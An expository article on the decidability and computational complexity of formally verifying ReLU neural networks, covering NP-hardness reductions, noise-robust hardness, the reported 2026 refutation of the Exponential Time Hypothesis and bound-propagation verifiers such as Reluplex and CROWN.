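# Expressiveness, decidability and tractability in the formal verification of learning systems

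## What a verifier is asked to do, and what can stop it

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system behaves as it should. Engineers have long used it on circuits and ordinary software, and more recently researchers have applied it to neural networks. A neural network is a function with anything from a few dozen to many billions of numerical parameters (weights), which are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 methods for just one kind of property, the earliest from 2010. Demand for verification comes mostly from uses where errors can cause serious harm, such as driving and medical diagnosis.

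A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification, which is a property written in a formal language, and reports whether the system has that property on every input the specification covers. How well any verifier can do this depends on how much the systems can compute and how much the language can express. A small addition to either can often turn an easy problem into a hard one, or into one that no algorithm solves.

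### Testing and proof

Consider the specification "for every pair of real numbers, the output is the larger of the two". Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two small networks to try it on. Both have two inputs, three intermediate neurons and one output. Each intermediate neuron forms a weighted sum z of the inputs and passes on max(0, z), a function that goes by the name ReLU. The first network computes

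ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first term equals x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise the first term is zero and the total is x₂. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the argument proves that the specification holds.

The second network has the same shape but irregular weights, like those training tends to produce. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). These are not the exact maxima, so suppose the specification allows an error of up to 0.25. All three tests now pass, but the specification is still false: on (10, 0) the network returns 10.85, and on (−5, −5) it returns 0.07. A diligent tester would probably find such inputs here, because there are only two numbers to vary. An image classifier may have many thousands, and no feasible number of tests comes close to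 covering their possible values. Passing tests therefore cannot prove a specification that covers every input, although a single failure refutes it.

Meng and colleagues point out that proof usually takes more resources than testing and requires detailed knowledge of the system, which for a neural network means access to all the weights. Proof also requires a property that someone can write down. Nobody can state in a formula which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. People can state properties such as robustness (small changes to a given picture do not change its classification), fairness (a loan decision does not change with the applicant's gender) and the equivalence of two networks. A proof covers only the written property, so a network may be provably robust around a picture of a dog and still classify every picture in that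 neighborhood as a cat.

### Four demands on a verifier

A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and *complete* if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every input is sound because it never returns "holds", so its only mistakes are false alarms. A verifier that accepts every input is complete, and its only mistakes are missed violations. Both are very fast because they return an answer without analyzing the system.

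Meeting both demands together is sometimes easy too, if the verifier need not always finish. Suppose the system is a computer program and the specification is "this program eventually stops". The verifier runs the program and answers "holds" once it stops. It never gives a wrong answer, and it accepts every program that does stop. But if the program loops forever, the verifier also runs forever, and its user can never tell whether waiting longer would produce an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A verification problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, however long that takes.

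A verifier that always halts can still take too long to be useful. If a system has 300 yes-or-no inputs, a verifier that runs it on every combination is sound and complete and always halts, but it has to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the system and the specification, where size is roughly the number of symbols needed to write them down. At size n = 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million, and one that needs 2ⁿ takes more than 10³⁰. This standard is coarse, since n⁵⁰ is also polynomial, and it doesn't measure practical speed.

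Soundness and completeness are properties of a verifier, while decidability and tractability are properties of the problem it is given, which pairs a class of systems with a specification language. When the problem is intractable, developers have to give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. According to Meng and colleagues, early tools for neural networks mostly kept soundness and completeness and gave up on finishing in reasonable time. Later tools, aimed at larger networks, commonly gave up completeness rather than soundness, because a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. A negative answer from such a tool means only that it found no proof.

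### Two places where expressiveness enters

The first is the class of systems, which matters even for a simple question: can an input that satisfies certain linear inequalities produce an output that satisfies certain others? This is the reachability question. If the second set of inequalities describes forbidden outputs, verification means showing that the answer is no. Bollig shows that when every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, reachability reduces to linear programming and takes polynomial time. With ReLU neurons it is NP-complete, a term explained below. For networks that also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and for a richer specification language, Bollig lists even decidability as unknown.

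What can be verified about a network also depends on how it runs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network only four neurons wide can carry out any computation a computer can if its output is fed back as its next input. Impossibility results about programs, such as Rice's theorem, can therefore apply to such networks. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) warns that results for exact real arithmetic may not hold on actual hardware, which rounds numbers to limited precision. Earlier work suggested that verification has higher complexity in that setting.

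Specification languages also differ in expressiveness, even if the network stays the same. "No two different inputs give the same output" needs only "for every", applied to pairs of inputs. "Every output value comes from some input" also needs a "there is" inside the "for every". *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses a 1985 theorem by Sontag to show that, for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is" determines how high the problem sits in a hierarchy of complexity classes.

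Wurm separates this from a second source of difficulty, whether unknowns are multiplied together. In an ordinary verification question, the inputs are unknown and the weights are fixed, so each product has only one unknown. If the weights are also uncertain, for example because memory faults may have altered them, the formula contains products of two unknowns, and the problem requires a different kind of arithmetic.

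### Three arithmetics

Many verifiers turn the network and the specification into one long formula and then determine whether the formula is true. What they can achieve therefore depends on the arithmetic the formula uses.

In *linear real arithmetic*, the unknowns are real numbers. Formulas can add them, multiply them by fixed fractions and compare the results, and can combine the comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". It is decidable, and one method for deciding a formula removes the unknowns one at a time until only comparisons between fixed numbers remain. For example, "there is a z with x < z and z < y" is true exactly when x < y, which has no z. Bollig instead proves decidability with finite automata (machines with a fixed, finite memory) that read the binary digits of all the numbers in parallel. Such a machine can check an addition digit by digit while storing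 little more than the carry, but there is no comparable shortcut for multiplying two unknowns.

*Real arithmetic with multiplication* lets unknowns multiply each other, so it can describe circles and the square root of 2. Alfred Tarski showed that this arithmetic is decidable too. His algorithm was too slow to be practical, and later researchers brought the time down to doubly exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential. Deciding only whether suitable values exist is NP-complete in the linear case. With multiplication, this problem defines its own complexity class, the existential theory of the reals, which is at least as hard as NP and probably harder.

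*Integer arithmetic with multiplication* is undecidable, even though there are fewer integers than reals. Bollig credits this result to Gödel. It holds because a whole number can encode a list. For example, 15,000 = 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ encodes the list 3, 1, 4. With addition and multiplication, a formula can state that some number encodes the step-by-step record of a given program running until it stops. An algorithm that decided all such formulas would also decide which programs stop, which Turing's theorem rules out.

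Undecidability here requires both whole numbers and multiplication. Whole numbers with addition alone form a decidable theory, and so does linear real arithmetic with an added predicate for "is an integer". Real arithmetic remains decidable with multiplication because its formulas cannot single out the integers. Linear real arithmetic illustrates the tradeoff in using a restricted language, since it has a decision procedure that always halts but cannot state that an output equals the product of two inputs.

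### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems by the time or memory they need as the input grows. The classes below come up repeatedly in the verification of learned systems.

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time |
| NP | Problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
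| coNP | The same with "no" in place of "yes" |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y…", or the reverse, with x and y short and the condition easy to check |
| #P | Counting problems: how many valid certificates an NP question has |
| Existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ) | Problems that reduce to whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution |
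| PSPACE | Problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs |
| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but with certificates and checking times that may be exponentially long |
| EXPSPACE | Problems that some algorithm solves with an exponential amount of memory |
| Undecidable | Problems for which no algorithm always halts with the right answer |

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and *complete* if it is also in the class. This sense of "complete", as in "NP-complete", is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.

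For reachability, the certificate is an input that produces the forbidden output, like (−5, −5) in the example above. Running the network once confirms it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that if some real input takes a ReLU network into a region bounded by linear inequalities, then so does some input made of fractions of polynomial length. The certificate can therefore be short, even though real numbers can have infinitely many digits. The same holds if the network runs repeatedly, as long as the number of runs has a limit, though the length may grow with that limit. A true specification has no such input, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for all true specifications. NP is therefore the natural complexity class for reachability, and coNP for verification.

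P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP also lies inside ∃ℝ. The second level and ∃ℝ are both inside PSPACE, which is inside NEXPTIME, which is inside EXPSPACE. Only some of these inclusions are known to be strict. The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s and early 1970s show that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than NP and EXPSPACE strictly larger than PSPACE. A problem complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. This conclusion, like undecidability results, does not depend on any unproved assumption.

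The rest is conjecture, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. A coNP-complete verification problem is tractable if and only if P = NP, in which case the whole polynomial hierarchy would be tractable too. Most experts expect that P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he believes this but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. Aaronson had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, and raised it by a point in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP.

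### Hard problems and easy instances

All these results concern problems, and a problem is an infinite collection of instances. A single instance, one network with one specification, has one right answer, so one of the two useless verifiers described earlier, which accept everything or reject everything, gets it right instantly. A hardness result rules out a single fast procedure that is right on every instance, but leaves open how long any particular network will take. Undecidability also leaves individual instances open. The halting problem is undecidable, for example, yet many programs obviously stop.

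Worst-case instances are often much harder than typical ones. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow observes that existing tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches where an earlier generation would have given up. Fortnow's 2026 post adds that the formal and practical answers could differ, since P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might not equal NP while solvers work well on everything people care about.

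Slightly perturbing a network's weights does not always make a hard instance easy. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that, for ReLU networks with a little random noise added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The networks may still have been designed to be difficult before the noise was added, so the result does not establish how hard ordinarily trained networks are to verify, which is largely a matter for experiment.

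## ReLU networks with linear properties: decidable, but NP-complete

A ReLU neuron is on if its weighted sum z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. The verifier can then use linear programming, which takes polynomial time to find the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Checking every combination of states this way settles any specification made of linear inequalities, so the problem is decidable, but the number of combinations can double with each neuron.

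### Splitting into cases

Consider a network with two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, 2x + y − 1)

The output is a − b, and the specification requires that it never exceed 0.6. At the four corners of the input square, the network returns 0, 0, 0 and −2. All four tests pass, but none is near the point where the output is largest. To find that point, a verifier goes through the four combinations of states, each of which makes the output a different linear expression.

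| Neuron a | Neuron b | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 − x − 2y | 0.5, at (0.5, 0) |
| on | off | x − y | 0.5, at (0.5, 0) |
| off | on | 1 − 2x − y | 0, at (0, 1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0, everywhere |

When both neurons are on, the inputs satisfy x − y ≥ 0 and 2x + y − 1 ≥ 0. Together with the limits on x and y, these inequalities describe a quadrilateral with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). A linear expression on such a region takes its largest value at a corner, and 1 − x − 2y equals 0.5, 0, −2 and 0 at these four. The other rows work the same way. No input in the square gives more than 0.5, so the specification holds. If the limit had been 0.4, the same calculation would have found a violation at (0.5, 0).

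In a deeper network, the verifier fixes the states in the first layer, which makes the weighted sums in the second layer linear in the inputs, and then repeats this layer by layer. A network with k neurons has at most 2ᵏ combinations, so the procedure always halts, and it is sound and complete. The right combination and the inequality that fails also form a second kind of certificate for reachability, which a single linear program can confirm. Wurm remarks that verification researchers have been re-proving this argument for a decade, although it is the simplest case of Sontag's 1985 theorem.

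When a network has few inputs, most combinations of neuron states never occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations of states, but 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists only the regions that exist. It starts with the whole input space and cuts it along the boundaries where first-layer neurons switch. On each piece the second-layer sums are linear, so the algorithm can cut the piece again in the same way, using linear programs to discard empty or flat pieces. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, there are at most on the order of n^(hd) regions, and the running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial.

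For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this takes polynomial time. But the exponent grows with both, and even a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons with ten inputs can have up to about 2.7 × 10²³ regions.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Complexity theorists prove that verifying a network is NP-hard by translating a problem they already know to be NP-hard into a question about a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT. Its input is a *3-CNF formula*, a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each of which joins three literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

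Wurm credits the complexity of reachability for ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues, whose 2017 paper introduced the verifier Reluplex, and to Sälzer and Lange, who published *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* in 2021. Wurm's own paper has a compact construction with two hidden layers. Each variable gets one input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. From z, four neurons in the first hidden layer produce two numbers:

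truth = 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1)

falsity = 2·max(0, ½ − z) − 2·max(0, −z)

The truth value is 0 up to z = ½, then rises linearly to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The falsity value is 1 up to z = 0, then falls linearly to 0 at z = ½ and stays there. For each clause, the second hidden layer adds the values of its three literals, using truth for a plain variable and falsity for a negated one, and caps the sum at 1. The cap takes two more neurons, since max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1) equals min(s, 1) when s ≥ 0. The output neuron adds up the capped sums.

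Take the formula with the three clauses "a or b or c", "not a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or c". Its network has 19 neurons, because the construction uses four per variable, two per clause and one for the output. Four inputs give the following values:

| Input (a, b, c) | a or b or c | not a or b or not c | not a or not b or c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
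| (0.7, 0.4, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is exactly the number of satisfied clauses. The network also accepts other real inputs, so we must show that none of them produces a higher output. Suppose we round each input above ½ to 1 and every other input to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, its three literals all had the value zero before, so the clause contributed nothing. Every other clause contributes at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. For example, the third row of the table rounds to the first, and its output of 1.8 is below the first row's 2.

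The construction needs the flat stretches in the truth and falsity values. If the network simply used z for a variable and 1 − z for its negation, setting every input to ½ would make each clause add up to 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1. The output would then indicate that all clauses are satisfied, whatever the formula.

Let m be the number of clauses. The specification "the output is at most m − 1 for every input" holds if the formula is unsatisfiable and fails otherwise, because a satisfying assignment is an input with output m. In the example, (1, 1, 1) violates "at most 2". Building the network takes linear time, so a sound and complete verifier that ran in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Reachability is therefore NP-complete and verification is coNP-complete.

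### Shallow networks and networks with few inputs

Hard formulas produce networks with many inputs, and Wurm's construction needs two hidden layers. Perhaps smaller or simpler networks are easier.

One hidden layer is enough for hardness. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this with Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each vertex gets an input between 0 and 1. For an edge between vertices i and j, two neurons compute max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. The output is the sum over all edges. If every input is 0 or 1, this counts the edges between the two groups. Fractional inputs can't give a larger output, because the output is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so each input can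 be moved to one of its endpoints without lowering the output. For a triangle, the output never exceeds 2, because at most two of the three edges can run between the groups.

Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the largest output of such a network within any constant factor is NP-hard.

Restricting the number of inputs d helps, as the region-listing algorithm shows, but the exponent in that algorithm's running time grows with d. A better algorithm would take time f(d) times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on d, where f can be any computable function. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm *fixed-parameter tractable*. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, a running time of 2ᵈ·n² is about a billion steps, while nᵈ is 10³⁰.

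Some properties of networks do have such an algorithm. For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and others had earlier found one that decides whether two different inputs can give the same output. Whether reachability also has one was an open problem at a 2025 conference on learning theory, and Froese and colleagues answer that it almost certainly does not. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. In the version they use, each vertex has one of k colors and the clique must contain one vertex of each color.

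The network has one input per color, whose value represents the chosen vertex. The vertices are numbered so that all pairwise sums are different, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. A sum of 5 can then only come from 1 and 4, whereas with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 it could also come from 2 and 3. Neurons that depend only on the sum of two inputs can therefore add a point when an edge joins the two chosen vertices, so the network needs no separate input for each pair. The output is at most one point for each color plus one for each pair of colors, and it reaches this bound only if the graph has the required clique. With four colors, the largest output is 10 if there is a clique and at most 9 if there is not.

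Because the network has only k inputs, a fixed-parameter algorithm for reachability would also give one for finding cliques. Researchers widely believe that no such algorithm exists for cliques, a conjecture known as FPT ≠ W[1]. W[1] is the lowest in a series of increasingly hard classes, and Froese and colleagues show that each further hidden layer makes reachability hard for the next class up.

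Depth alone can make verification hard. If the number of layers can vary, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Each layer can split every interval on which the network is linear into many more, so the number of intervals can grow exponentially with depth. Deep networks can be hard to verify even when they are narrow, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves NP-hardness at width four for networks that run repeatedly.

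### Random noise on the weights

The networks in these proofs have regular weights, such as 2, −2 and ½, while training produces irregular ones. If the hardness depended on this regularity, trained networks might be easier to verify. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, is a precedent. It takes exponential time on some contrived problems but is fast on nearly all others. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 by showing that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes even the contrived problems easy on average.

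Soltanalian's result, mentioned earlier, shows that noise does not do the same for ReLU networks. In the exact version, an adversary chooses the network, and then independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias. The noisy values are rounded to a finite number of binary digits so that the verifier still gets an exact problem. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier then runs in expected time polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and the inverse of the noise level. BPP contains the problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, and most researchers think it does not contain NP. The theorem already applies at a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to networks with one hidden layer and original weights between −1 and 1.

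This is hard to prove mainly because noise could easily change the right answer. In Wurm's network, the maximum output for a satisfiable formula differs by 1 from the maximum for a formula whose best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied, however many clauses there are. A large network has many noisy weights, and their combined effect could exceed that difference.

Soltanalian avoids the problem with a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network for these formulas has four neurons per clause, all in one hidden layer. Three of them add ⅓ for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts the surplus if more than one literal is true, so every satisfied clause adds exactly ⅓ to the output. With 600 clauses, the maximum output is 200 for a satisfiable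 formula and at most 180 for one of the others. A specification with the limit 190 leaves a margin of 10 on either side.

Both the margin and the total effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the outcome depends on which grows faster. The constants in the proof bound the expected effect of the noise on the output by about 5.4 for 600 clauses, well within the margin. With m clauses, the probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore give a randomized algorithm for 3-SAT, which would add the noise, run the verifier, and stop it if it took far longer than expected.

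Soltanalian also compared two families of networks numerically. In one, every block of eight clauses contains a clause that must fail, and in the other only one block does. The experiment measured the noise level at which the right answer was provably safe in half of the random draws. As the number of blocks rose from 1 to 128, that level barely changed in the first family, from 0.00115 to 0.00113, but fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 in the second. Noise can thus disturb hard instances that depend on a single clause, but enough hard instances don't depend on just one. The theorem doesn't rule out fast verifiers for networks with few inputs, few neurons that can change state, or special architectures.

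### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, it has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. It could still have one that takes 2^(√n) steps for n variables, far fewer than trying all 2ⁿ assignments would take. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would rule this out. It states that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of papers have assumed ETH to show that known algorithms for other problems are about as fast as possible.

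In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

If the number of clauses is at most proportional to n, the factor log log n disappears. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below δn for every positive δ. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the checked version of OpenAI's result gives a slightly slower algorithm that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

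Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a formula of three variables and the clauses "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. If the clauses had no variable in common, one could count the solutions to each separately and multiply. So the method replaces b in the second clause by the mixture (1 − T)·b + T·c, where T is an adjustable number. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", so the formula splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. Between these points, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. The value and slope at T = 1 are therefore enough to calculate the value at T = 0, the desired count of 5. For large formulas the line becomes a polynomial of high degree, and most of the proof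 deals with limiting the computation needed to reconstruct it.

The gain over older methods is purely asymptotic. Because √log n grows extremely slowly, the constants hidden by the O-notation can cancel the improvement even for enormous n. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound falls below 2ⁿ only beyond about 10³² variables if the hidden constant is 2, and 10¹²⁶ if it is 3. They also extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. With those constants, the guaranteed bound beats exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

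The best older algorithms are faster than exhaustive search, so the new ones overtake them only on even larger inputs. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's published algorithm overtakes them on general 3-SAT at around 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to 2 to the power 8.6 billion. For the easier case of counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, they lower the crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. Majdoddin also shows, counting only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm built on the same grid-like scheme can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. As they stand, these algorithms will not make any verifier faster.

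The refutation matters more for what theorists can prove about verification. Several of the results above rest on other assumptions, which remain as plausible as before.

| Result about ReLU networks | Assumption | Status since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability is NP-complete | None | Unchanged |
| No sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Random noise does not make verification fast on average | NP not contained in BPP | Unchanged |
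| No algorithm takes f(d) times polynomial time for d inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unchanged |
| With fixed depth, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d | ETH | Needs a new assumption |
| Time must be exponential in the number of neurons | ETH | Slightly weaker version survives under an older hypothesis |

The older hypothesis for the last row is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. An algorithm with exponent n^0.99 would contradict it. The new algorithms do not, because they divide the exponent n only by roughly the square root of its logarithm, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

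Brunner and colleagues also show that if a translation from 3-SAT produces instances roughly proportional in size to the original formulas, this hypothesis gives a lower bound for the target problem, with a small loss in the exponent. Verification is not among their examples, but Wurm's network meets this condition, because its number of neurons is proportional to the number of variables and clauses. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no sound and complete verifier can handle all networks with N neurons in time 2^(N^0.99). ETH would exclude every running time of the form 2^o(N), including slower ones such as 2^(N/√log N).

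The refutation of ETH weakened the bound on the number of inputs more. Froese and colleagues finished the current version of their paper in September 2026, a few weeks before the refutation. They had concluded that listing all regions was essentially the best possible method, since any algorithm for networks of fixed depth would need time n^Ω(d). A similar bound applied to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Both bounds depended on ETH, and the one on inputs used its consequence that finding a clique of k vertices takes time n^Ω(k). Because ETH is false, the arguments no longer prove anything about running times, although the bounds may well be true.

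A newer conjecture by Szeider, discussed by Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, could replace ETH. It concerns graphs whose vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns, where the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes kᵏ steps, or 2^(k log k), and Szeider conjectures that no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. The October algorithms are not known to achieve slower growth for all such graphs. Szeider's conjecture implies that finding a clique of k vertices takes time n^Ω(k), just as ETH did. Together with the reduction by Froese and colleagues, it would therefore restore their n^Ω(d) bound for verification. This is an inference, since Molter's paper is about graphs and related problems rather than networks.

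The opposite question is whether the faster algorithms for 3-SAT also give asymptotically faster verifiers. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) prove that if a machine can guess and check a problem's certificates in t steps, an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem in time 2^O(t/√log t). This general bound applies to reachability, but t includes the time to read all the weights, and two adjacent layers of 500 neurons each have 250,000 weights between them. The bound is therefore much weaker than the one from case splitting, which needs at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ linear programs for these 1,000 neurons.

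A direct translation into 3-SAT has a similar problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the speed-up carries over to problems with a sufficiently compact translation, such as finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. The speed-up disappears if an instance of size n needs about n log n variables, because the extra logarithm outweighs the saving of √log n. A formula for a ReLU network must represent the network's weighted sums, and a standard encoding uses separate variables for their binary digits, so there can be many more variables than neurons. It appears to be open whether some verifier can decide reachability for every network with N neurons in time 2^o(N), ignoring polynomial factors.

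## What ReLU verifiers achieve in practice, and what they give up

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried their verifier Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the situation of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The researchers specified ten properties, one of which requires a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

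With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, so Reluplex delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. It uses separate variables for each neuron's weighted sum, z, and its output, and searches for values that would violate the property with an extended simplex method. At first, some neurons' values may break the rule that the output equals max(0, z). Reluplex repairs those neurons one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs did not finish.

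The same networks and properties are now a standard benchmark of 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all 186 in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45, not counting start-up time. Some of this progress comes from better hardware, but the leading tools also work differently. They calculate bounds on the output and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

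### Bounding the output

Interval bounds take the least computation. The verifier takes the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight to find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum. It does the reverse for the highest value, then passes the resulting intervals to the next layer.

The small network from the previous section has inputs x and y between 0 and 1, neurons a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, 2x + y − 1), and output a − b. The specification limits the output to 0.6, and the true maximum is 0.5. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x + y − 1 lies between −1 and 2, b lies between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it combines a = 1 with b = 0, which never occur together. The only input with a = 1 is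 (1, 0), where b is also 1.

The error from interval arithmetic can grow from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron computes their sum and another their difference, so both lie between −2 and 2. Adding the two neurons gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4.

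Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum z is always positive or always negative in the region under study, the neuron is *stable* and behaves linearly, so it needs no approximation. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the *triangle relaxation* replaces the neuron's output h by three inequalities:

h ≥ 0

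h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Every point the real neuron can produce lies on one of the triangle's two lower edges, so a bound that holds for the whole triangle also holds for the network. No smaller convex set contains all these points.

A linear program can find the largest output that the triangles allow, but solving one for every neuron of a large network is slow. The method CROWN therefore replaces the two lower edges by a single line, h ≥ λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. It substitutes these lines backward from the output to the input, until it has one linear expression in the inputs, whose maximum on a box is easy to read off. In the example, this gives

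a − b ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 − λ(2x + y − 1).

The bound depends on the choice of slope. The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 with λ = 0 and 1.5 with λ = 1. With λ = ¼ the terms in x cancel, which leaves ¾ − ¾y and a bound of 0.75. An extension called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes for all unstable neurons together.

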